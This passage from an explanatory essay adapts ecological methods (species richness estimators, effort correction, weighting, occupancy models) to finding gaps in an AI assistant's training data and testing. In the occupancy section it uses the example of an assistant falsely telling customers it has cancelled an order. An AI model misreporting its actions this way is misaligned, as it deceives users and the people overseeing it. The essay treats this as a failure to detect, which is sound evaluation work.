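The two methods agree until the sample has doubled, then diverge by a factor of two. The developer can't tell from the first 1,000 requests which is right.

Whether to keep collecting depends on how much harm the missing types could do. Reading another 1,000 requests would cut the unseen share from 6% to about 3% and reveal about 44 new types, leaving at least 46 unseen. If the developer only wants the assistant to handle common requests, it could reasonably stop. But if the assistant receives 50,000 requests a month, 6% is 3,000 requests of kinds that no reviewer has looked at, and some of them may be about medicines. Random reading is a slow way to find those, since the developer would need to read about 4,500 requests to have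 a 95% chance of seeing a particular type that makes up one request in 1,500. It would do better to keep the random sample for measuring what is missing and search for dangerous types where they are likely to occur. The 60 singletons also need more examples, since one is rarely enough to train on.

### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers have tried these methods on a problem similar to the developer's. A fuzzer is a program that tries to crash another program by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. If it runs for a week without finding a crash, the tester wants to know how likely it is that a fault remains. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the program's code as its species. The unseen share is then the chance that the next input takes a new path. A new fault would show up as a new path, so this is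 also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new fault.

Böhme gives the example of a fuzzer running on an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, including 447 singletons and 70 doubletons. The unseen share was about 7 in a million. Chao1 put the total at about 6,370 paths, so the fuzzer seemed to have found 78% of them. Twelve hours later it had found only about 150 more, but the estimated share found had risen to 98%. After a week it had found 5,392 paths out of an estimated 5,408. The 12-hour estimate of the total, supposedly a minimum, was therefore about 18% above the one-week estimate, and it came down only because the fuzzer kept running.

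In the main experiment, Böhme ran the fuzzer on six widely used programs, ten times each for 100 hours. The average estimate of the total came within 10% of its 100-hour value in the first 12 hours for four of the programs, and within 48 hours for the other two. The 100-hour value is itself an estimate and may be too low. For the library libxml2, the figures at 48 hours imply a total of about 9,900 paths, but runs extended to 800 hours found 10,846 on average. Forecasts of up to four hours ahead were within about 8% of the correct number over the first two days, although in the early hours they ranged from 20% too low to 50% too high.

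This is good evidence that the formulas work on something other than animals, at least with tens of millions of inputs. A developer testing an assistant will usually have only thousands of conversations, and having a person read a conversation costs far more than having a machine check an input.

### Estimating what a language model has not shown

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply the same idea to a model's knowledge. Their procedure, KnowSum, gives a model the same request many times, discards answers that don't match an outside source, groups answers with the same meaning, and counts how often each group appears. It then forecasts how many new groups would appear in further answers, using a version of Good and Toulmin's formula that gives less weight to the later terms.

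In one experiment, Li and colleagues asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. Two names counted as one theorem if they led to the same page on Wikipedia or one of two mathematical websites. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and the newer ChatGPT-4o named 702. But when unseen theorems were included, the estimated total was higher for ChatGPT-4o (1,189) than for ChatGPT-3.5 (1,064). For some models, the gap between the number named and the estimated total was larger when they were asked to name diseases. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters named 1,777 diseases and had an estimated total of 7,564.

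The team checked the forecasts by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many theorems appeared only in the hidden part. The predictions were close when the hidden part was one, two or three times the size of the rest. But the published totals come from forecasts for 100 times as many answers, far beyond both the range the team checked and the range for which Orlitsky and colleagues offer useful guarantees. The answers also weren't independent, because a model that lists 20 theorems tends not to repeat itself. The reversed ranking is therefore only a plausible guess.

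KnowSum's counts could still be useful to a developer that generates synthetic data. Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times to invent a dream job and grouped similar answers. DeepSeek-V3's answers fell into seven groups, while a much smaller Llama 3 model's fell into 770. If a developer's generator behaves like DeepSeek-V3, the unseen share will soon be close to zero, but that shows only that the generator will produce little that is new, and users may ask for hundreds of things that it never writes.

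### What can go wrong with request logs

The developer chooses its types of request, just as it chose its cells, and the estimate depends on that choice. If reviewers gave every request its own type, all 1,000 would be singletons and the estimated unseen share would be 100%. If they put everything under "customer question", it would be zero. More moderate changes can matter too. In the theorem experiment, Li and colleagues first accepted only names that contained the word "theorem", then also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar terms. The estimated share of ChatGPT-4o's knowledge that had appeared fell from 59% to 40%, while the share for the larger Llama model rose slightly, from 84% to 87%. A sensible rule for the developer is to put two requests in the same type if good examples of one would teach the model to handle the other. It should write the rule down before sorting and use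 it for every language it wants to compare.

The formulas also assume that each request is an independent draw. A customer who asks the same question five times in slightly different words makes a rare type look common, which removes a singleton and lowers the estimate of what is missing. Eriksson recommends counting groups rather than individuals, such as a day's catch instead of a single butterfly, and shows that the forecast still works for up to a doubling of the sample if the groups are of limited size. The developer could count each customer, or each conversation, once per type. It shouldn't remove similar requests from different customers, because that turns doubletons into singletons and makes the unseen share look too large.

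When a conversation contains several types of request, f₁/n becomes the expected number of new types per conversation. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis*, a 2026 conference paper on software testing, notes that this number is an upper limit on the chance of finding any new type.

Requests also change over time. Eriksson tested forecasts on messages from a social network and found them excellent when the messages were shuffled but poor when the messages stayed in the order they were sent. A developer can check for this by using the first half of its log to forecast the second half. If the forecast fails, the log from before a new feature or a holiday season is probably of little use for forecasting requests after it.

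Adaptive search causes a more serious problem. People who look for failures in a model usually try variations of any prompt that caused trouble. Böhme's fuzzer did the same, keeping inputs that reached new code and altering them further, and for the image library the number of paths sometimes jumped after it had seemed to level off. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, a later paper that Böhme co-wrote, found that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk" when the search adapts. A tester who trusts them may stop when the campaign should run many times longer. The developer's estimate of unseen failures should therefore come from a separate set of randomly drawn conversations, not from the prompts its testers collected by following up on failures.

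Finally, a labelling mistake often creates a false singleton, because a request that a reviewer misreads tends to end up in a type of its own. Suppose that 20 of the developer's 60 singletons, or 2% of all its labels, are really examples of types already on its list. Correcting them leaves 40 singletons, which lowers the estimated unseen share to 4% and the estimated minimum number of unseen types from 90 to 40.

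Errors in reading DNA look like new species, so biologists who identify microbes from DNA have this problem on a larger scale. Chiu and Chao simulated a 10% error rate and found that the number of singletons kept rising as the sample grew, whereas without errors it eventually fell. A developer can watch for the same rise as its reviewers work through the log. Chiu and Chao also estimate the true number of singletons from the numbers of species that appear two, three and four times. In a sample of viruses from pig faeces, this reduced the number of singletons from 8,025 to 2,831 and the Chao1 minimum from 62,057 species to 10,261. Two other correction methods gave about 2,000 and 846,000 species for the same sample, so a formula can't reliably correct data with this many errors.

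Deleting the doubtful singletons doesn't help either. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, warn that common DNA software removes singletons by default, which makes Chao1 meaningless because the formula depends on them. The same problem arises if someone has already filtered rare or odd requests out of a log. The developer has an easier fix than the biologists, because it can ask a second reviewer to reread all 60 singletons before calculating anything.

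## Correcting counts for uneven collecting effort

The invented developer drew its 1,000 requests at random, so a type that appeared often in the sample was probably common in the log. Records of failures rarely come from random samples. Suppose that over a year its reviewers read 100,000 English conversations and found 400 in which the assistant did something the customer hadn't asked for. They read 500 Swahili conversations and found 10. The failure rate is 2% in Swahili and 0.4% in English, so it is five times as high in Swahili even though the English count is 40 times as large.

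With only ten cases, the true Swahili rate could plausibly be from 1% to nearly 4%, but even 1% is more than twice the English rate. The raw counts also don't show how many customers the failure affects. If the assistant has a million English conversations a month and 200,000 Swahili ones, it fails about 4,000 customers in each language.

Dividing by effort gives a fair comparison only if the reviewers chose conversations the same way in both languages. If they read English conversations at random but opened Swahili ones only after a complaint, the 2% would be too high. The developer therefore needs to record how reviewers chose each conversation as well as how many they read.

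### Effort as a term in the model

Dividing a count by collecting effort assumes that doubling the effort doubles the count. This holds when counting cases in randomly drawn conversations, but not when checking whether a species lives in a place, because searchers find most of what is easy to find in the first few hours. Ecologists can instead estimate the relationship between effort and finds from the data.

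*Spatial models to account for variation in observer effort in bird atlases* (Wilson, Brauning and colleagues, 2017) corrects for uneven effort in two surveys of Pennsylvania's breeding birds, conducted in 1983–1989 and 2004–2009. Volunteers listed the species they found in each of 4,937 blocks, roughly 5 km across. The median block received five more hours of effort in the second survey, but 37% of blocks received less than in the first.

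For each species, the model estimates the chance that volunteers record it in a block from the records in neighbouring blocks and the hours that volunteers spent there. In its simplest form, the effect of those hours is:

effect of effort = (h / B)^D

Here h is the hours spent in the block, B is a standard number of hours, and the model estimates D from the data. If D is 1, the effect doubles when the hours double. If D is 0.5, the hours have to quadruple before the effect doubles. Another parameter lets the curve level off completely. Wilson and colleagues then predicted where each species would have been found if every block had received 40 hours in both surveys.

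In the raw records, the number of blocks with a given species rose by 6.2% on average, and 109 of 151 species seemed to have spread. After the correction, the average rise was 3.5% and only 84 species had spread. Many of the apparent gains came from volunteers spending more time looking.

Some species also took more effort to find than others. Volunteers who found an ovenbird at all usually found it quickly, but the predicted number of blocks with ruffed grouse was still rising after 50 hours. A developer should expect failures to differ in the same way. Reviewers notice at once when the assistant replies in the wrong language, but it may take a pharmacist to notice a wrong dose. A single correction for all failures would therefore be too large for some and too small for others.

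The corrected figures are hard to check because nobody knows where every bird was. Wilson and colleagues hid a quarter of the blocks and predicted what volunteers had recorded there. For five of six species, a model that included effort and neighbouring blocks gave the predictions that correlated best with the records. But a model without effort ranked the blocks better for four of the six.

A survey in West Virginia offers better support. Its organisers chose about one block in six as a priority, based on its position on the map, and volunteers covered these blocks thoroughly. They found the Carolina wren in 91% of priority blocks but in only 38.9% of all blocks. The model, which used the records from all blocks, estimated 90.4%. The developer could copy this design by picking some cells in advance, having reviewers read the same large number of conversations in each, and comparing its corrected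 figures with the results from those cells.

Hours are an imperfect measure of effort. Wilson and colleagues suspect that volunteers under-reported the time they spent searching at night. Total hours are also a poor measure of the effort spent looking for owls if nearly all of those hours were in daylight. Similarly, the time reviewers spend on plain chat is a poor measure of the effort spent looking for failures in unattended tasks.

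### When nobody recorded the effort

Many collections have no record of hours, so ecologists look for a substitute, such as the number of visits. The second Southern African Bird Atlas Project asks volunteers to spend at least two hours in a grid square and list every bird they encounter. In *The second Southern African Bird Atlas Project* (2017), Hugo and Altwegg counted the lists for each square in South Africa, Lesotho and Swaziland. Volunteers had visited about 75% of squares at least once, but fewer than 16% ten times or more. A map of all squares with any record would therefore make coverage look much better than it is.

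The length of a list can also stand in for collecting effort. Someone who reports 40 species from one outing probably looked hard and wrote down everything, whereas someone who reports a single species may have noted only a rarity. Ecologists can include list length in their model and compare how likely a species is to appear on lists of equal length. But a short list may also come from a thorough search of a habitat with few species. Developers face the same ambiguity with review notes. If a reviewer wrote down one problem in an afternoon, the reviewer may have been careless, or the assistant may have done well.

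The developer's data are often presence-only, such as a file of bad answers that users reported. Ecologists with such data use a species distribution model, which compares the places where people found a species with background places that modellers usually draw at random from the whole region. If collectors kept to the roads, the model wrongly identifies roadside conditions as the species' habitat.

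Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009), in *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models*, proposed taking the background from places where collectors had found a "target group" of similar species by similar methods. For a rare orchid, the background would be every place with a plant record. The number of orchid records in a place depends on collecting effort multiplied by how common the orchid is, and the number of plant records depends on the same effort multiplied by how common plants are, so comparing the two cancels out the effort.

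Phillips and colleagues first showed how large the problem can be by simulating an artificial species in Ontario, with collectors who sampled the south 50 times as heavily as the north. A model with a random background produced a map only weakly related to the species' true distribution, while a model also given the places where collectors had looked and found nothing came close to the true distribution. They then compared random and target-group backgrounds for 226 real species in six regions, testing the predictions against separate surveys that recorded absences as well as presences. The target-group background improved average accuracy for every modelling method they tried. The choice of background mattered as much as the choice of method, and the target-group background helped most where collecting was most uneven.

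Suppose the developer's users have reported 3,000 bad answers in English and 60 in Swahili. Sixty of the English reports and six of the Swahili ones concern refunds in the wrong currency. The developer can use all the reports in a language as the target group. Wrong-currency refunds make up 2% of the English reports and 10% of the Swahili ones, so they are probably a particular weakness in Swahili, although six reports is a small sample.

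The method can't recover the overall rate, because if every kind of failure were five times as common in Swahili, all the shares would stay the same. It also assumes that people look for the species as hard as they look for the rest of the group, once the model has accounted for the conditions it measures. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a plant that thrives on disturbed ground, which is also where roads and towns are. The model would be wrong unless it included disturbance. In the developer's case, a news story about wrong refunds in Kenya could prompt Swahili speakers to check the currency more carefully, and reports of currency errors would rise even if the assistant hadn't changed.

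### Discarding the surplus

Thinning is a cruder correction that needs no information about effort. The ecologist lays a grid over the map and keeps one record per square, or sets a minimum distance between records and deletes those too close together. Developers can similarly thin training data by removing near-duplicates, using a similarity threshold instead of a distance. Sampling fewer examples from the largest cells has a similar effect.

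In an early comparison, *Mapping Species Distributions with MAXENT Using a Geographically Biased Sample* (2014), Fourcade, Engler and colleagues removed some records of a turtle, a salamander and an invented species to create four kinds of bias, then tried five corrections. Thinning the records to one per grid square was consistently among the best. The researchers also noted that thinning can't supply data for places nobody visited, and that it may remove a real pattern if a species is denser in some areas.

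Ten years later, Fourcade helped to test the method again, with worse results. In *No optimal spatial filtering distance for mitigating sampling bias* (2024), Lamboley and Fourcade looked for the best distance between records, trying up to 1,000 km, for two invented species in Europe, one that tolerates many climates and one that tolerates few. Thinning often did nothing or made the model worse. It helped mainly with large, strongly biased collections of the tolerant species. There the model kept improving as the distance grew, so they never found a best distance. At large distances, fewer than ten records were often left. At 1,000 km, the models' average overlap with the true distribution was only 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match.

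Inman, Franklin and colleagues (2021) reached a compatible conclusion using 100 invented species in *Comparing sample bias correction methods for species distribution modeling using virtual species*. Adjusting the background to match where people had looked usually improved the predicted maps more than thinning did. For species with narrow requirements, the corrections sometimes made predictions worse. This should concern AI developers because a rare behaviour that appears only under particular conditions resembles a species with narrow requirements, and deleting any of its few examples could remove an essential one.

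Thinning can make models less accurate because it discards records, and the number of records matters so much. *Data quantity is more important than its spatial bias* reports a simulation of 110 invented species in Ireland. The simulated collectors followed the real patterns of Irish bird, butterfly and moth recording, and averaged between 2 and 200 records per species. Moth recording was the most uneven. The number of records accounted for 78.5% of the explained variation in how well the models ranked places, the choice of modelling method for 14.8%, and unevenness for only 6.7%. On a different measure of accuracy, the modelling method mattered most, but unevenness still mattered least.

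Biased data may still need correction. The simulation grouped records into checklists by date, place and observer, and treated any species missing from a checklist as not found. This is almost the same as the target-group method, so the models already included a correction for much of the bias. The number of records also varied a hundredfold, a range wide enough for it to have a large effect.

In the simulation, models with few records per species improved quickly with more records, even very uneven ones. Once a group had many records, as Irish birds and butterflies do with more than 2,000 per species, further improvement probably required more even coverage. By analogy, a developer with only 50 examples of refunds should collect any more it can get, however uneven, but one with 20,000 mostly English examples would probably gain little from another thousand in English.

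### Weighting a sample to match its target

Survey statisticians usually keep all their data and count some of it more than the rest. This is simple with a probability sample, in which every member of the population had a known, non-zero chance of being drawn. Each sampled member's weight is 1 divided by that chance. If the developer's reviewers read one in 100 English conversations and one in ten Swahili conversations, each English conversation they read counts as 100 and each Swahili one as ten.

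If nobody knows the chances, as with volunteers' sightings or scraped text, statisticians can use poststratification. They divide the population into cells and give each example this weight:

weight = N / n

N is the size of the example's cell in the population, and n is the cell's size in the sample. The developer can use shares instead of sizes, so a cell with 20% of the target distribution and 5% of the examples gets a weight of 4.

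In *Descriptive inference using large, unrepresentative nonprobability samples*, Boyd, Stewart and Pescott tested poststratification and four other adjustments on heather in Britain. They chose heather because land-cover maps and botanical records show fairly reliably where it grows. Botanists had sampled 43% of Britain's 1 km squares in 1987–1999 and 62% in 2010–2019, and both samples underrepresented heather. Boyd and colleagues weighted the squares by population density, road length, protected land, public access and elevation.

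After most of the adjustments, the weighted samples closely resembled Britain in their roads and elevation, but the estimates of heather improved much less. For the first period, four of the five methods came closer to the truth than the unweighted sample did, and for the second period only one did. The share of squares with heather had fallen by 4.7 percentage points, but two methods estimated that it had risen. None of the 95% confidence intervals for the change included the true value.

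Boyd and colleagues conclude that the five measurements didn't capture the important differences between the squares that botanists visited and the rest. Adding soil acidity and climate didn't help. The developer would have the same problem if it weighted its examples by language and topic when the important difference was that its paid writers never sound angry. The weighted data would match the target on both, but the assistant would still be unprepared for angry customers.

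Bowler, Boyd and colleagues, in *Treating gaps and biases in biodiversity data as a missing data problem*, explain when weighting can work. If the reasons for a gap have nothing to do with what the ecologist is measuring, the gap makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the two are related, weighting can correct the bias only if the ecologist has measured whatever connects them. Weighting can't correct for the Bengali speakers who gave up on the assistant, because the log contains nothing about what they would have asked.

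In a simulation by Bowler and colleagues, every correction did better than no correction. Weighting helped the most and discarding data the least. But they assumed the ecologist had a fairly good measurement of whatever caused the gaps. The heather test is probably closer to what a developer will face.

### What weighting costs

Suppose that the developer has 10,000 examples, of which 9,900 are in English and 100 are in Swahili, and it wants the two languages to count equally. Each English example gets a weight of about 0.505 and each Swahili example a weight of 50, so that each language totals 5,000. The standard formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average, is:

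effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights add up to 10,000, and their squares add up to about 252,525, so the effective size is 100,000,000 / 252,525, or about 396. Half of any weighted average now depends on 100 examples, and the many English examples can't make that half more precise. The developer can use the same formula to compare its options.

| What the developer does | Examples used | Effective size |
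|---|---:|---:|
| Weights the two languages equally | 10,000 | 396 |
| Discards all but 100 English examples | 200 | 200 |
| Weights Swahili to a 10% share | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| Adds 9,900 English examples, then weights equally | 19,900 | 398 |
| Adds 100 Swahili examples, then weights equally | 10,100 | 784 |

Weighting examples is better than discarding them, and modest weights reduce precision far less than large ones, so statisticians often cap extreme weights. In the last two rows, 100 new Swahili examples help much more than 9,900 new English ones. The formula assumes that examples vary about as much in both languages, and it applies directly to averages such as a weighted test score. It is only a rough guide for training, since a model can learn things from English that help it in Swahili.

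Weighting can't help an empty cell. The formula for the weight divides by the number of examples in the cell, which is zero, and there are no examples to apply a weight to. The developer has this problem with Bengali examples of unattended tasks. Bowler and colleagues suggest merging cells until each contains some data, which makes it possible to calculate the weights. But if the developer merged Bengali with Spanish, the Spanish examples would stand in for both languages, and its table would no longer show that the Bengali examples are missing.

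Weighting does little for a nearly empty cell. The developer has 12 Swahili examples of tools that act, while the average for a language and setting is 2,160. To reach the average, each example would have to count 180 times, and the assistant would still be trained on only 12 different conversations.

### Weights inside a neural network

Training adjusts a network to reduce its total error, and an example with a weight of 50 adds 50 times as much to that total as it would with a weight of 1. A small model can't fit every example, so the weights determine which errors remain. A large neural network may be able to fit all of them, without fitting some worse in order to fit others better.

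Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs, with cat-to-dog weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test photographs the networks labelled as dogs, but the effect mostly disappeared after enough passes through the data. Removing some of the photographs of one animal did make the networks favour the other, and weights failed to correct this. That experiment is close to the developer's situation, where the aim is to make up for missing examples.

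Their explanation draws on proofs about simpler networks. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training moves the boundary between the classes toward the position farthest from the nearest examples on each side. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Repeating an example has the same weakness, because the copies lie in the same place. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) developed a fuller theory of why the effect of weighting fades.

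L2 regularisation, a common penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of importance weighting in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but the size of the correction then depended on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on the same collection of photographs and again found that the effect faded as training continued.

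Unlike these classifiers, large language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times and can't fit it all, so weights still affect what they learn. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls the weighting of whole domains critically important. *DataFlex* (2026) points out that selecting data amounts to giving each example a weight of 0 or 1, and mixing data amounts to giving each domain a weight. In this sense, Wettig and colleagues were reweighting when they improved test scores by changing the mixture of topics and formats in their corpus.

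Weights don't always help, even in pretraining. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers weighted artificial training tasks to imitate a mixture they knew worked better. The weights improved the models somewhat with one kind of starting mixture, mainly on test tasks very unlike the training ones, but made practically no difference with another.

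Post-training comes closer to Byrd and Lipton's setting, because the datasets are small and the model may go through them several times. Even so, the effect of the weights may not have time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the networks with extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, and developers normally trained BERT for three or four. Weights would therefore still matter in a normal run, but training for longer could remove part of the correction.

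*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reweights two public post-training collections, repeating examples when a domain has too few to fill its intended share. It reports diminishing returns from adding data to any one domain, which is another reason to avoid very large weights.

Rewriting training examples may do more than changing their weights. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares the two methods in four open-weight language models. The researchers picked the training examples that seemed to have the most influence on a behaviour, such as declining to answer, then either changed the examples' weights or rewrote their responses. Rewriting changed the behaviour more, and the change lasted longer. The experiments covered only behaviours where it is obvious what a better response would look like.

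The developer should therefore read its four Swahili examples about ordering medicines before giving them more weight. If two of them show the assistant placing the order without asking about allergies, the extra weight would reinforce that mistake.

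## Telling an absent behaviour from one that was not detected

A coverage gap depends on how the assistant behaves, so the developer has to test the assistant as well as examine its data and its reviewers' records. If five probes of a cell reveal no failure, either the assistant behaves well there or it fails in a way that all five probes missed. Ecologists separate these two possibilities with occupancy models.

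### Estimating occupancy from repeated visits

*Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) introduced what became the standard occupancy model. Its two unknowns are ψ (psi), the chance that the species is present at a site, and p, the chance that one visit detects the species if it is present.

Suppose that volunteers visit a pond five times and hear toads only on the second and fourth visits. The toads must be there, so the probability of this record is:

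ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

If volunteers hear nothing in K visits, the toads may have been there and gone unheard every time, or they may not live there. The probability of an empty record is the sum of the two possibilities:

ψ(1 − p)^K + (1 − ψ)

Multiplying the probabilities for all the ponds gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole set of records for any chosen ψ and p. A computer then finds the values of ψ and p that maximise the likelihood. Estimating both requires repeat visits. If volunteers go to each pond once and hear toads at 30% of them, toads might live at 30% of the ponds and always call, or live at 60% and call half the time.

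MacKenzie and colleagues tried the model on records from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads after sunset at 32 wetlands in Maryland. They analysed 29 of these, because nobody had visited the other three in the right season. Volunteers visited each of the 29 wetlands nine times on average and heard American toads at 10 of them, or 34%. The model estimated that toads lived at 49%, though this estimate is rough, with plausible values from about a quarter to three quarters. Volunteers heard the spring peeper, a small frog, at 83% of the wetlands, and the model estimated 85%.

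MacKenzie and colleagues also tested the model on simulated surveys of 20 to 60 sites. It gave good estimates when p was at least 0.3 and each site had at least five visits. With only two visits, p had to be about 0.5. When p was 0.1, the model sometimes estimated that the species lived almost everywhere, because the records were too sparse to distinguish an empty site from one where every visit had missed the species. They advise distrusting an estimate close to 100% of sites if p is below 0.15 and there were fewer than seven visits.

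### Probing an assistant as if it were a set of ponds

The developer can fit the same model to the results of its probes. No published study seems to have fitted an occupancy model to a language model's behaviour, so this is a proposal. The closest work is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which uses a related method, capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the size of a population from how often the same animals turn up in separate samples. The paper applies it to AI agents' actions that are missing from logs, using only synthetic data.

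Suppose the developer is looking for cases where the assistant falsely tells a customer that it has done something, such as cancelling an order. The developer tests each of its 240 cells with five different requests. The failure appears at least once in 80 cells, and 144 times in total. As before, these numbers are invented.

In the 80 cells with detections, 144 of the 400 probes, or 36%, revealed the failure. This overestimates p because it leaves out the cells that have the failure but where no probe revealed it. The value that fits is about 0.3. With p at 0.3, five probes reveal the failure at least once in 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of the cells that have it. The expected rate in the cells with detections is then 0.3 / 0.83, or 36%, as observed. If the 80 cells are 83% of the cells with the failure, about 96 cells have it, so ψ is 96/240, or 0.4. About 16 of the 160 cells with no detections therefore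 have the failure.

The developer can calculate the same thing for a single cell. After K clean probes, the chance that the failure is still there is:

ψ(1 − p)^K / (ψ(1 − p)^K + 1 − ψ)

With ψ at 0.4, p at 0.3 and five clean probes, the probability that a cell still has the failure is 0.067 / 0.667, or about 10%. Twelve clean probes reduce it to 0.9%. To reach twelve, the developer would need seven more probes in each of the 160 clean cells, or 1,120 in total, which is fewer than it has already sent. The number of probes needed rises steeply when the failure is harder to trigger.

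| Chance that one probe reveals the failure | Chance that it is there after five clean probes | Clean probes needed to get below 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2% | 7 |
| 30% | 10% | 12 |
| 10% | 28% | 40 |
| 1% | 39% | 417 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 4,188 |

In the last two rows, five clean probes have told the developer almost nothing.

The starting value of ψ also matters. If 80% of the Swahili cells with tools that act had the failure, such a cell would still have a 40% chance of having it after five clean probes. MacKenzie and colleagues let ψ depend on the kind of wetland and p on the air temperature. The developer could let ψ depend on the language, the setting and the number of training examples, and p on features of the request, such as its length.

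The comparison with ponds is inexact because toads either live in a pond or don't, whereas an assistant chooses its words partly at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that many requests have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, even when the model refuses nearly every time. The developer therefore has to choose a threshold. It might count a cell as having the failure if at least one request in 20 triggers it, and treat rarer failures as a separate problem.

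### Updates, repeated prompts and uneven cells

The occupancy model assumes that nothing changes between visits, which ecologists call closure. *Spatial Clustering of Citizen Science Data Improves Downstream Species Distribution Models* (2024) warns that estimates can be biased without it. MacKenzie and colleagues kept only the records made between the first and last dates on which anyone heard each species, so that silence outside the calling season wouldn't count as a missed detection. A log that spans two versions of an assistant doesn't satisfy closure, but the developer can achieve it more easily than ecologists can by testing one frozen version with the same instructions and tools throughout.

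The model also assumes that each visit is an independent chance to detect the species. Suppose that 30% of the requests in a cell always trigger the failure and the rest never do. Five requests drawn at random will all miss it 17% of the time, as the formula predicts. But if the developer draws one request and sends it five times, all five attempts will miss the failure 70% of the time. Sending one request repeatedly shows how the assistant responds to that request, but the developer needs different requests to learn about the cell.

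Similar cells are not independent either. If the assistant falsely claims in Spanish to have issued refunds, it probably does so in Portuguese too. The 240 cells therefore provide less information than 240 unrelated ponds would, and the estimates are less precise than the formulas imply.

A more serious problem is that the failure may be easy to trigger in some cells and hard in others. Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts*, studied the ecological version, in which a pond with many toads is noisier than a pond with one. If r is the chance of detecting any one animal and a site has N of them, the chance of detecting the species there is:

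p = 1 − (1 − r)^N

If a visit has a 10% chance of detecting each toad (r = 0.1), it has a 65% chance of detecting at least one in a group of ten (N = 10). For the assistant, N is roughly the number of different things in a cell's requests that can trigger the failure.

Suppose that 96 cells have the failure, as before, but a single probe reveals it 50% of the time in half of them and 5% of the time in the other half. Five probes per cell would, on average, reveal it in about 57 cells and produce about 132 failures in total. The basic model would then estimate that p is about 0.44 and that about 60 cells have the failure. If no probe revealed the failure in a cell, the model would put the chance that the cell still has it at about 2%, but the true figure is 21%. Most detections come from the cells where the failure is easy to reveal, so the model overestimates how reliably probes reveal it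 in the others.

Royle and Nichols correct for this by assuming a form for the distribution of N across sites and estimating it along with r. Turek, Wehrhahn and Gimenez (2020), in *Bayesian Non-Parametric Detection Heterogeneity in Ecological Models*, instead sort sites into groups with different detection probabilities and let the data determine the number of groups. This was the most reliable of the approaches they compared in simulations. But neither method can reveal much about cells where the failure almost never appears, because most of those cells have empty records.

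### Mistakes by an automated judge

The basic model also assumes that nobody ever reports a species that isn't there. Developers often have a language model judge the assistant's responses, and it can both miss failures and report false ones. Missing some failures does little harm, because it only lowers p, which the occupancy model estimates anyway. False alarms do more harm. If the judge wrongly reports a failure in 3% of sound responses, 12 probes will produce at least one false alarm in 31% of the sound cells. Adding probes to catch more failures raises that percentage.

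Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, measured how much false detections inflate occupancy estimates. They played recorded frog calls to observers, so they knew which sites counted as occupied. The basic model overestimated the number of occupied sites by nearly 80%. In a real survey of pickerel frogs, they estimated a false detection rate of only 2.7% per visit, but allowing for it cut the estimated share of occupied sites by more than half.

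Their solution requires some certain detections. In the frog survey, observers also searched some ponds and identified animals by sight or in the hand. The extended model adds the chance of a false detection at an empty site, and uses the certain detections to estimate how many of the uncertain ones are false. Only some sites need both methods, provided those sites are representative. In the experiment with recorded calls, estimates became highly accurate when only a small portion of the true detections counted as certain. In simulations, using both kinds of detection worked better than discarding the uncertain ones.

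The invented developer would get the certain detections by having people reread conversations. With 1,200 probes and a 3% false alarm rate, the judge would report about 176 failures, about 32 of them false. A reviewer could reread all 176, and the developer could then go back to the basic model. With hundreds of thousands of probes, the developer would need to have a sample reread and use the extended model. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026) addresses the same problem for sound recordings and camera traps by combining an occupancy model with a rule for choosing which machine classifications an expert should check next.

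### Whether the correction is worth its cost

Not all ecologists think the correction is worthwhile. Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, fitted occupancy models to records of two small Australian birds in woodland patches surrounded by pine plantations. Observers had visited each patch twice per survey. For the yellow-rumped thornbill, the estimates swung between 0% and 100% with no consistent pattern. In a worked example where the chance of detecting a bird depended on how many there were, the corrected estimates were about as biased as the uncorrected ones. Welsh and colleagues concluded that the extra data collection and modelling were not worth the effort in such cases, and that ignoring missed detections can sometimes give better results.

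Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014), in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, repeated the simulations and agreed that the correction can do worse in small surveys. With 55 sites, two visits and a true occupancy of 40%, the corrected estimate had 2.8 times the mean squared error of the uncorrected one. With five visits, the errors were about equal. But when the researchers raised the true occupancy to 80% and made the birds harder to detect, the uncorrected estimate barely changed, and an ecologist could not have told from it that it was far too low. Even in Welsh and colleagues' example of varying numbers, the corrected estimates had errors 7–28% smaller than the uncorrected ones. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues considered that example extreme, because the birds were almost undetectable at many of the sites where they lived.

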